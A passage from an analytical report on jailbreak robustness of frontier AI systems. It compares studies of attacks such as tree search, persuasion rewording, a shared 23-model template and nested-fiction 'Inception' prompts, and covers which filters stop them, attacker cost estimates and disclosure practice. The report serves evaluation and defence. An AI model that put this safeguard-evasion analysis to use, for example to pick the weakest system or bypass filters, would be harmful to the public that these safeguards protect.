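Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon's technique had produced nothing special. It tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws in the report. It also named eight models that could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. These were five of its own, from the small Claude Haiku 4.5 up to Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

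This is good evidence that the ability is common. Moussouris, who had read the report, also expected other leading models to find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in the result because its newest product was offline, but anyone with the report could repeat the test on publicly available models.

The test does not show that the same jailbreak works on other companies' systems. A jailbreak can transfer only to a system that would otherwise refuse the request, and GPT-5.5 may not refuse it. Anthropic said in its first statement that other public models could find these flaws without any bypass. Its officials blurred the difference between a jailbreak that transfers and a model that doesn't need one when, according to Axios, they told the government that the jailbreak "could be achieved with other models".

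To test whether the technique transfers to GPT-5.5, researchers would need to take cyber requests that the model refuses, present them as defensive maintenance, as Amazon's researchers did, and count how many it then answers. They would also need to include some requests more serious than those in the report. The technique might well transfer, because every developer has to let its models repair code, but Anthropic's comparison provides no evidence either way.

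Anthropic was right that these particular answers were available elsewhere, but officials could still reasonably worry more about a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards than about the same flaw in a weaker system's. GPT-5.5 completed 34% of the steps in the V8 test, compared with 78% for Mythos 5. If one technique fully bypassed the safeguards on both GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the attacker would get much more from Fable 5.

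### An independent test of three Claude models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 through a hosted developer interface. The study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An open-weight model that does not refuse requests wrote the attacks. In the tree-search attack, it wrote several versions of a request, dropped the weak ones and improved the others using the target's replies. In the persuasion attack, it reworded the request once without seeing any reply. Five AI judges from different companies reviewed each apparent success, which counted only if at least four found the answer harmful.

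All three models faced both methods on every request, a total of 15,652 attempts each.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
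| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Cybersecurity requests, both methods | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |

Fable 5 was the most robust overall, but it returned an empty reply in 44% of attempts. Once Franco excluded empty replies, tree search worked about as well on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. Persuasion still worked less often on Fable 5, so the empty replies can't explain all of its advantage.

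The empty replies may have come largely from the classifiers, since a model trained to refuse normally does so in text. The results by subject also point to the classifiers, which cover only a few subjects. On cybersecurity, which they cover, Fable 5 gave four harmful answers and Opus 4.8 gave 134. On misinformation, which is outside the listed subjects, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 21.7% of the time, the worst result of the three.

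Franco's study can't confirm that explanation. It lists output filters and monitoring among the production safeguards it did not model, and it does not establish which of Anthropic's classifiers were active behind the interface. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also have different weights, so the gap between them could come from the weights, the safeguards or both. Running the same attacks on Mythos 5 would have separated the two causes for cybersecurity, because Mythos 5 has Fable 5's weights without its cyber classifiers.

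The study provides little evidence about Amazon's technique. Fable 5 was public for only three days before the suspension, so Franco probably tested the version with the new classifier. The judges were also looking for answers more harmful than routine help with code. In tests of two other kinds of attack, fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play templates succeeded on Fable 5 in only 17 of 46,956 attempts, and a method that repeatedly revises one prompt succeeded 4.7% of the time. A technical fault stopped the prompt-revision test about halfway through the subcategories.

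The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less reliable. Franco tested it months later with a different attacking model, which may have been better at persuasion. Franco argues against this explanation, partly by claiming that the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under tree search is "exactly zero" among answered attempts, but the study's own figures are 9.74% and 12.07%. Franco also credits Fable 5.1 with a large improvement in child safety, where tree search's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. But persuasion's success rate on the same requests rose from 0.1% to 4.6%, so the combined rate hardly changed, from 5.15% to 5.02%.

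## The same attacks tried on several companies' systems in 2026

Franco's three targets all came from Anthropic, so we can't tell from them whether other companies' systems have the same weaknesses. Two large experiments in 2026 each applied the same attacks to several companies' systems. A researcher tried a single fixed text on 23 models, and FAR.AI sent 1,500 combinations of known techniques to each of four leading products.

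### One template on 23 models

The fixed text is a template with a slot for any harmful request. The researcher came across it in September 2025 while working on monitors for AI agents, and has not published it. It combines several techniques others had already described. Getting it to work on one model took two or three hours. Within about three days, the researcher had confirmed that it worked unchanged on three of four leading models.

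For the full test, the researcher inserted 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks from ClearHarm, the collection that McKenzie and colleagues also used. The test covered 23 models from seven developers, not including OpenAI. The researcher gave most models the requests twice, once with reasoning (text that a model writes for itself before it answers) off or at its minimum and once with it set high. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and helpful it was, and only a 1 counted as a success. The table shows some of the results.

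| Model | Developer | Success, reasoning off or minimal | Success, reasoning high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 100% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 99.4% | not available |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 91.6% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 20.1% | 0% |
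| Grok 4 Fast | SpaceXAI | 17.3% | 30.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 0.6% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 0% | 0% |

One jailbreak template worked almost every time on models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and Moonshot AI, so a gap in one company's filter can't explain its success. Newer models from Anthropic and Meta resisted it almost completely, which suggests the weakness was common but avoidable. However, the researcher had been reporting the template to companies since September 2025, and some of them may have trained or filtered against it specifically.

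DeepSeek V4 Pro is also vulnerable to attacks that don't use this template. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak made for the model's predecessor worked on it unchanged. Attacks on the new model succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested.

### What stopped the template

Meta's two models, Llama 4 Maverick and the newer Muse Spark 1.1, differ most sharply, and the researcher attributes the difference to the safeguards around Muse Spark. With reasoning at its minimum, Muse Spark's interface returned an empty reply to 114 of the 179 requests, which suggests that a filter blocked them. Only one of the other 65 got an answer with a perfect score, and the grader probably misjudged it, because the answer opened with a refusal and added little. If Muse Spark's weights were as vulnerable as Maverick's, nearly all 65 should have succeeded. Either the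 model's refusal training stopped them, or a second filter did so without returning an empty reply.

Grok's results also show more than one layer of defense. SpaceXAI's interface blocked 30% to 41% of the requests when the researcher sent them plainly, but none when they were inside the template. Grok 4.5 still fully answered none of the templated requests with minimal reasoning and only one with high reasoning. In its visible reasoning, Grok often mentioned a flag for biological risk just before it refused.

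The template failed on all three recent Claude models. Anthropic's interface blocked about half the requests to Opus and Sonnet but none of those to Haiku, so Haiku may have resisted through its training alone. Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the requests when they came without the template, mostly on the grounds that the information was already public, but none when they came with it. The template apparently made those requests look more suspicious.

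### What reasoning changes

With the same weights, Kimi K2.5 gave harmful answers to 99.4% of the requests without reasoning and 23.5% with it. For its successor, Kimi K3, the rate fell from 20.1% without reasoning to zero with it, and at least 86% of its reasoning texts described the prompt as a jailbreak attempt. Reasoning could also lead a model to the wrong conclusion. In the 42 cases where Kimi K2.5 still complied, its reasoning was about two and a half times as long as in the other cases and included justifications such as the information already being public.

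Reasoning made some models more vulnerable. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to accept the template at once and used the extra text to plan a more detailed answer. Grok 4 Fast also became more vulnerable, but its reasoning was hidden, so the researcher could not see why. Extra reasoning probably helps only when training has taught a model to use it to question the request.

The reasoning setting belongs to the deployment layer, because a provider can change it without retraining, but its effect depends on the weights. It protects a model only if attackers can't turn it off. Anyone who runs Kimi K3's open weights can turn reasoning off, and the template broke the model 20% of the time in that setting.

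Reasoning also gives a provider more text to monitor. With high reasoning, Meta's interface blocked all 179 requests to Muse Spark, compared with 114 without it. The researcher considers this fairly strong evidence that Meta screens the model's reasoning, although Meta has not confirmed it.

### One attack with several working parts

The researcher also removed the template's six components one at a time and tried the shortened versions on some of the older models, with reasoning off. Removing one component cut the share of requests that got harmful answers from 100% to about 2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only from 96% to 47% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another component mattered mainly for Gemini 3 Pro, and a third made no difference on any model.

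This makes it harder to infer a shared cause from a shared attack. A template with several components can work on two models for different reasons. If one company trains its model to resist one component, the same training may do little for a competitor's model that is vulnerable to another. This may also explain why some attacks transfer between models that are not very similar by Angell and colleagues' measure. But the most important component mattered on nearly every model, so the models probably shared at least one weakness. Removing a component also shortens the prompt, and the researcher did not fully separate the two effects.

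### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

A single template can miss weaknesses that other attacks would find. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's public ranking, therefore starts from 67 known techniques, which can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker assembled 500 more without tuning them for any particular model. The researchers tested all 1,500 on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through the companies' own interfaces. They tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, after Anthropic had added the classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report.

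The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical requests that have little legitimate use even when the user states no purpose. Two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half are simpler but openly harmful.

Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team eliminated combinations in three rounds. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a subject, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. The team then tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the subject. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 (75%) in at least one subject.

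| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's 1,500 combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, but none were for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The previous models from the same two companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all of them. A technique can therefore work against one company's current product and fail against another's.

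The expert mostly found more jailbreaks of the same kind. The team compared success rates for Grok and Gemini across the five subjects and found that the expert's combinations tended to work best in the subjects where random ones did (a rank correlation of 0.93). Some techniques raised success rates on both models and in every subject, while others helped on only one model or in only some subjects. As with the template, the two products seem to share some weaknesses but not all.

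Timm and colleagues tested most models at or near their highest reasoning setting because they expected that to make jailbreaks harder. In the first round, however, they tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium setting. By the team's reasoning, this should have made the two models easier to attack, so it can't explain their better results.

### What the dollar figures measure

The average costs in the table are simple. They are the money the team spent on testing, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and 63 variations on one idea are not 63 separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding the first:

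cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × duplication factor

Their imagined attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise tries 95 more, for a total of 103, to confirm it. If 20% of combinations pass the first check, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 20% × 95 = 27 attempts per combination. If one combination in 50 is universal, finding it takes about 50 × 27 = 1,350 attempts, or $135 at a hypothetical 10 cents each. The duplication factor is 1 when the successful combinations are all different and rises as they become more alike. A factor of 2 would raise the cost to $270.

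The formula can't be applied to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because the team found no successful combination for either. The $14,000 comes instead from a statistical rule. If 1,000 random tries all fail, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about three in 1,000, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 combinations. The team reports the same lower limit, $14,200, for every case in which it found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini. The figure therefore depends more on the size of the search than on the strength of either system, and it doesn't show which is harder to break.

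The two methods can give conflicting results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch statement, puts the price of a universal Grok 4.5 jailbreak for cyberattacks at $24 and calls cyberattacks Grok's weakest subject. The formula for a first jailbreak gives a price of $206, the highest of the four subjects in which Grok failed. This could happen if many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies of one another.

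The launch statement also claims that a $58 attack got harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". The technical report doesn't support this, because the report required success in only one subject and found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

### Blocked requests and protected subjects

Timm and colleagues also sent all 360 requests to each system without any jailbreak and recorded how often the interface rejected a request before the model wrote anything. The next table lists the shares rejected, which are averages for the two kinds of request, alongside the estimated cost of finding a first universal jailbreak.

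| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39%, $102 | 1%, $307 | 1%, none found | 100%, none found |
| Biological | 82%, none found | 99%, none found | 90%, none found | 100%, none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6%, $136 | 0%, $393 | 11%, none found | 100%, none found |
| Explosives | 0%, $164 | 0%, $316 | 8%, none found | 100%, none found |
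| Cyber | 0%, $206 | 0%, $581 | 88%, none found | 100%, none found |

The team found no universal jailbreak in the table's nine cases where the interface rejected most of the plain requests, but found them in eight of the other 11. For both Gemini and Grok, it found none in biology, where the interface rejected most requests, and found them in all four other subjects. Each system used the same weights for all five subjects, so the filter is a likely reason for the difference. Training could also explain it, since companies train their models more heavily on some subjects than on others. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on an earlier version, Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker.

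GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a system can resist universal attacks without rejecting many requests at the start. Its interface let through almost every chemical request and about nine in ten requests on explosives and nuclear weapons, yet none of the 1,500 combinations was universal against it. Possible explanations are OpenAI's refusal training and a filter that checks the model's reasoning or its answer. The count of requests rejected at the start would not include those blocked by such a filter.

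The table doesn't show how Fable 5's weights handle plain requests, because none reached them. A filter that catches some plain requests may also do little against disguised ones. Grok's interface rejected 39% of the chemical requests, but a first jailbreak was still cheapest to find in chemistry.

### How much "none found" is worth

FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, which do not change in response to the target's replies. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, and FAR.AI calls its result a floor, not a certificate of safety. Attackers who adjust after each refusal are a greater threat to well-defended systems. Franco's tree search, which works this way, drew harmful answers from Fable 5 about 5% of the time, although it covered a much wider range of subjects. Davies reported that his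 team at UK AISI had jailbroken every system it tried.

The automated graders may also have missed some universal jailbreaks. Three graders had to agree before an answer counted as a success, and when checked against 600 human-labelled answers, they missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the misses were evenly spread, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology the graders missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67%. The misses can't have been quite so even, because ten combinations passed in biology on Grok 4.3. Still, where no universal jailbreak for biology was found, the result is weaker evidence than it looks.

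The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI probably aren't due to graders missing successful jailbreaks. People on the team read 100 randomly chosen answers from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreaks.

The graders checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Cunningham and colleagues had found that some disguises made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate. Timm and colleagues advise against relying on this loss of accuracy, citing more recent research in which it disappears as models become more capable. They tested only ordinary chat, without the tools that make many models easier to misuse. Their cost estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

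### Rankings that depend on the attack

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in opposite order in the two experiments. Grok gave one full answer in 358 attempts with the template, but FAR.AI's expert produced 385 universal jailbreaks against it. Gemini did far worse than Grok against the template and better against FAR.AI's combinations. Gemini's weakest subjects also differed between the experiments. With reasoning at its lowest setting, it fully answered 26 of 29 cyber requests in the template and only 35 of the other 150. In FAR.AI's test, cyber was the most expensive of the four subjects in which Gemini failed.

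A company that had blocked the template or trained its model to recognise it could score well on one test and badly on the other. The experiments also used different thresholds. One counted individual answers, while the other counted combinations that worked on most of a subject. But a different threshold alone can't reverse the order of two models, so the choice of attack must matter too.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* found similar reversals among 15 models. Single-message attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks over longer conversations succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time. The success rate was more than 54 percentage points higher in longer conversations for Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 Fast, but lower for three Amazon models. A company that tests its product with only one kind of attack may therefore fix the wrong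 weakness first.

Some differences between companies persist across tests. The security company F5 publishes a monthly ranking based on its own attacks. Its *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026) placed Fable 5 at the top in August and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. The strength of a system's defences also has little to do with how capable its model is. Davies found that scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

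By December 2026, outside testers had examined or were examining successors to all of FAR.AI's four targets except Grok. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 54 models by the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. On chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 tries on Astra and 12 on Neon.

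Both rates are consistent with FAR.AI's zeros for OpenAI, because getting one successful answer is much easier than finding a technique that works on three-quarters of a subject. Gemini 4 Neon's rate for biological weapons was 6.2%, slightly worse than for chemical ones. FAR.AI had found Gemini 3.1 Pro much better protected in biology, but the two tests differ too much to show that Google's biological safeguards have weakened.

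### Telling from outside which layer failed

Outsiders usually see only a commercial system's final answer, so they can't easily tell which of its layers failed. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) tried to find out by designing attacks for particular layers.

They divide safeguards into four checkpoints. Two examine the request, one for harmful words and one for harmful intent, and two examine the answer in the same ways. They designed 13 techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint, and applied them to 81 harmful requests. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received 1,104 prompts, including the plain requests. Claude Sonnet 4 also graded the answers, from level 0 for a full refusal to level 3 for full compliance, and the researchers calculated:

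weighted success rate = average of (level ÷ 3)

| Target of the attack | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Words in the request | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Intent of the request | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Words in the answer | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Intent of the answer | 82% | 80% | 78% |

Overall, the three systems complied fully with 22.6% of the prompts, but the weighted rate was 52.7% because three slight leaks count as much as one complete answer. GPT-5 complied fully with only 7% of the prompts aimed at the intent of the request, but the weighted rate for those prompts was 62%.

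Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's results don't establish their conclusion that checks on the answer are the weakest part of current defences. As they acknowledge, the attacks aimed at the answer also disguised the intent of the request, so the attacks' success reflects both changes. They describe the four checkpoints as a useful abstraction, not a claim about how the systems work inside. A model with no filters could produce the same rising pattern if its refusal training covered blunt requests better than subtle ones, as Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalization would predict.

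A simple control would be to run the same prompts on an open-weight model by itself, without filters. If the same pattern appeared, it could not be evidence about filters. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju suggest testing open models in future work but have not yet done so.

The grading adds to the doubt because the grader saw the general category of harm but not the original request, so it could not check whether an answer fulfilled that request. Some attacks replaced a harmful question with a related one that defenders might ask. The grader could count a good answer to that question as a leak even if it was of little use for the original purpose.

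The study's comparison of individual attacks is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on where the checkpoints are. Two techniques that disguise the spelling or structure of a request worked less well than plain requests on all three systems. Claude sometimes pointed out the trick before refusing. Similarly, Opus 4.6 refused requests inside the template that it had answered without the template. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that encoded requests could get past GPT-4, so companies appear to have made progress against at least the simplest disguises.

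Empty replies can also suggest a filter, but a filter may send a short standard message instead. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash's refusals of the template had a median length of 33 tokens, so they might be such messages or brief refusals from the model itself. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju also cite work by Deng and colleagues, who used response times to infer that commercial chatbots checked both requests and answers.

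Testers have begun to record these clues systematically. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a new safety index on December 1, looks at how models refused as well as how often, and separates refusals by the interface from refusals by the model. Such counts can identify the layer that stopped an attack. They are less informative about an attack that succeeds, because every layer has let it through and an outsider can't see which came closest to stopping it. The provider may be able to, if its records include the score each filter gave the request.

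## What happened when shared jailbreaks were reported

When one jailbreak works on several companies' products, each company decides separately whether to retrain its model, add a filter or do nothing. Comparing their responses could help locate the cause, but companies have disclosed so little about what they did that outsiders mostly learn only whether the attack still works.

### Two jailbreaks on eight chatbots

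Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has received reports of software vulnerabilities and coordinated repairs among the affected companies. In April 2025 it applied the same procedure to two jailbreaks, described in notice VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT/CC, 2025). David Kuszmar reported the first, called Inception, which places one fictional scenario inside another. Jacob Liddle reported the second, which starts by asking the model how it should *not* reply.

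Inception worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. The second jailbreak worked on all of these except Meta AI. Both needed almost no rewording between services, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness. This inference is reasonable because eight companies are unlikely to have left the same gap in their filters by chance. But CERT/CC tested finished products, so we can't tell from the notice whether the common weakness came from how the companies trained their models or from similar filters.

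CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, Meta on March 18, and X, then listed as Grok's vendor, on April 8. It published its notice on April 25, giving the companies 17 to 50 days to respond. The notice includes a reply only from DeepSeek, which wrote that the model had made up the supposed internal details in the example and that it considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack", not a flaw in its architecture. CERT/CC then recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception, although the same notice lists it among the affected services and DeepSeek accepted in its reply that a jailbreak took place.

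The notice also says that various vendors sent statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. It doesn't name them or describe the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the vendors retrained a model, adjusted a filter or blocked the exact text in the report.

### Reporting the 23-model template

Rich Barton-Cooper, who found the template described in the previous section, began trying to notify the affected companies in September 2025. He and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that both companies' main programmes had heavy restrictions.

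Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a severity grade based on criteria they can't see. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent. If a jailbreak works on several systems, a researcher who reports it to one company may no longer be free to warn the others.

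Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which let them flag a bad answer but not explain the method that produced it. SpaceXAI provides an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company evidence that his template had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

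*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI.

Institutions with a formal relationship to the companies have an easier time reporting jailbreaks. Davies says his team at UK AISI reported attacks to OpenAI and Anthropic and worked with both companies on fixes. But Gleave, whose organisation tests models for several developers before release, says companies dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for fixing them.

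Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies may also prefer not to acknowledge reports, because a written record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them later. They offer no direct evidence that any particular company stayed silent for this reason. Their account is one-sided, since both find jailbreaks themselves and the companies have not given their version of these exchanges.

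Some developers repaired the weakness. Grok 4 was among the models that the template broke most reliably in autumn 2025, but in later tests the template worked on only 11% of requests to Grok 4. Because the model's name stayed the same, SpaceXAI probably changed the deployment layer, although it could have updated the weights without renaming the model. SpaceXAI never answered the researcher and has not confirmed that it acted on the report, but it may have used the information anyway.

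Other developers released new models that were still vulnerable. The template worked on 98.3% of requests to DeepSeek V3.2 and 99.4% to its successor, V4 Pro, with reasoning off. Google's models improved gradually. With reasoning at or near its minimum, the template's success rate was 95.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 56.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15.6% for the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash. Training against the template or filtering for it would probably have produced a sharper drop, so Google's figures look more like general progress than a response to the report. Barton-Cooper shared the template with the affected developers he could contact, but there is no public list of them, so DeepSeek may have ignored the warning or never received it.

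Google says it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The two sides may be talking about different repairs. Changing how a model generalizes from its refusal training could well take years, while a company can retrain a classifier in weeks, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report on Fable 5. Google's argument is a good reason not to promise quick retraining, but it doesn't explain why researchers should have nowhere to send the details of a jailbreak.

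### Repairs that may not last

A fix can disappear when a company replaces the model. In December 2026, *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, relayed a researcher's claim that the Inception jailbreak still worked on Claude when he retried it with exactly the same prompts shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing. He had earlier reported two jailbreaks to the company, which marked them "resolved". He said Anthropic had not answered his messages.

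The article links to *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), an essay in IEEE Spectrum that identifies the researcher as the man who reported Inception to CERT/CC. Kuszmar published the essay in July, so it can support the original findings but not a test he made months later. The claim that Inception still works therefore rests on his word, and no public reply from Anthropic is known.

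If he is right, Anthropic may have fixed one model and lost the fix in a later one, or closed the report without fixing the underlying weakness. The subject of the requests could also matter. Kuszmar's seven jailbreaks produced advice on enriching uranium as well as instructions for petrol bombs and methamphetamine, and the last two fall outside the subjects that Anthropic's classifiers mainly cover. Kuszmar argues that even a basic blocklist would have caught the prompts he reused. A blocklist would do little against a reworded attack, but a company that reruns reported prompts on each new model would at least notice when an old prompt starts working again.

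FAR.AI has documented a similar reversal at Google, this one involving plain harmful requests instead of jailbreaks. In 2025, FAR.AI gave developers the results of a test of whether models try to persuade people of extreme positions when asked. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, OpenAI and Google then made fixes that helped improve GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that Gemini 3 Pro had lost the improvement and almost never refused such requests, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted fewer than 10% of them. A fix to one model evidently doesn't carry over to its successor unless the developer makes sure it does.

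Old jailbreaks often keep working simply because nobody fixes them. Futurism describes a study from Ben-Gurion University in which a technique more than seven months old still worked on many leading chatbots. Anthropic's record looks better in a count by the security company 0DIN. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 previously known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The government's suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum. The decline could come from retraining, Fable 5's new classifiers or both.

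### The cheapest route

Suppose that one company does make a lasting repair. Whether the public is any safer depends on what attackers do next. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker whom one system refuses will probably try others, so the safety of everyone depends largely on the weakest systems within reach. If an attacker can choose freely among n systems, the price of a jailbreak is the lowest of their individual prices:

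price to the attacker = min(cost₁, cost₂, …, costₙ)

FAR.AI's average cost of finding a universal jailbreak was $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and over $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. If a successful repair made a system as resistant as the best two, finding a universal jailbreak for it would also cost over $14,000 on average.

| Systems repaired | Cheapest remaining route |
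|---|---|
| None | $58, through Grok |
| Gemini only | $58, through Grok |
| Grok only | $278, through Gemini |
| Grok and Gemini | over $14,000 |

On these figures, Google's repair adds nothing to the attacker's costs while Grok stays weak, but it adds more than $13,700 if SpaceXAI has already repaired Grok. Either company's repair would achieve little by itself, which is an argument for getting them to act together. Further investment by Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't change the lowest price until both Google and SpaceXAI had caught up.

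### When the cheapest system isn't good enough

An attacker needs a system that can do the job, so the minimum price should cover only the systems capable of a given task. The argument instead treats all four as interchangeable. If only Fable 5 could write a certain exploit, a $58 jailbreak of Grok would be useless, and the price would depend entirely on Anthropic's safeguards. For a task that all four can do, Fable 5's safeguards would hardly matter.

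FAR.AI's dollar figures also leave out the risk of losing an account. The hypothetical search in the previous section took about 1,350 attempts and cost $135. If the provider closed an account after every 20 attempts and a new one cost $10, the attacker would need 68 accounts and pay another $680. Bans are less effective against someone who receives a finished jailbreak, because that person may need only a few messages. A ban also applies only at the company that imposes it, so an attacker who loses an account at OpenAI can start again at Google unless the two companies share information about such users.

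A bigger difficulty is that FAR.AI's comparison covers four closed systems and no open-weight models. A public jailbreak already works on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so for any task that model can do, the lowest price of a jailbreak is close to zero whether or not anyone repairs Grok and Gemini. DeepSeek could release a safer successor, but it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Repairing the closed systems therefore prevents misuse only of abilities that the open models lack.

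The $14,000 figure is a lower limit for a search through fixed combinations of known techniques, not for what a skilled attacker would have to pay. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a later universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models for which FAR.AI's search found none. For experts of this kind, the gap between the strongest and weakest systems may be much smaller than the gap in dollar figures.

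A narrower claim still holds. If an attacker has little skill and wants help with a task that several closed systems can do but open ones can't, how hard the task is depends on which of those systems is easiest to jailbreak. Publishing a ranking may even help this attacker by saving them some trial and error. But it also puts pressure on the lowest-ranked companies, and the attacker could probably identify the same systems from social media.

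### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

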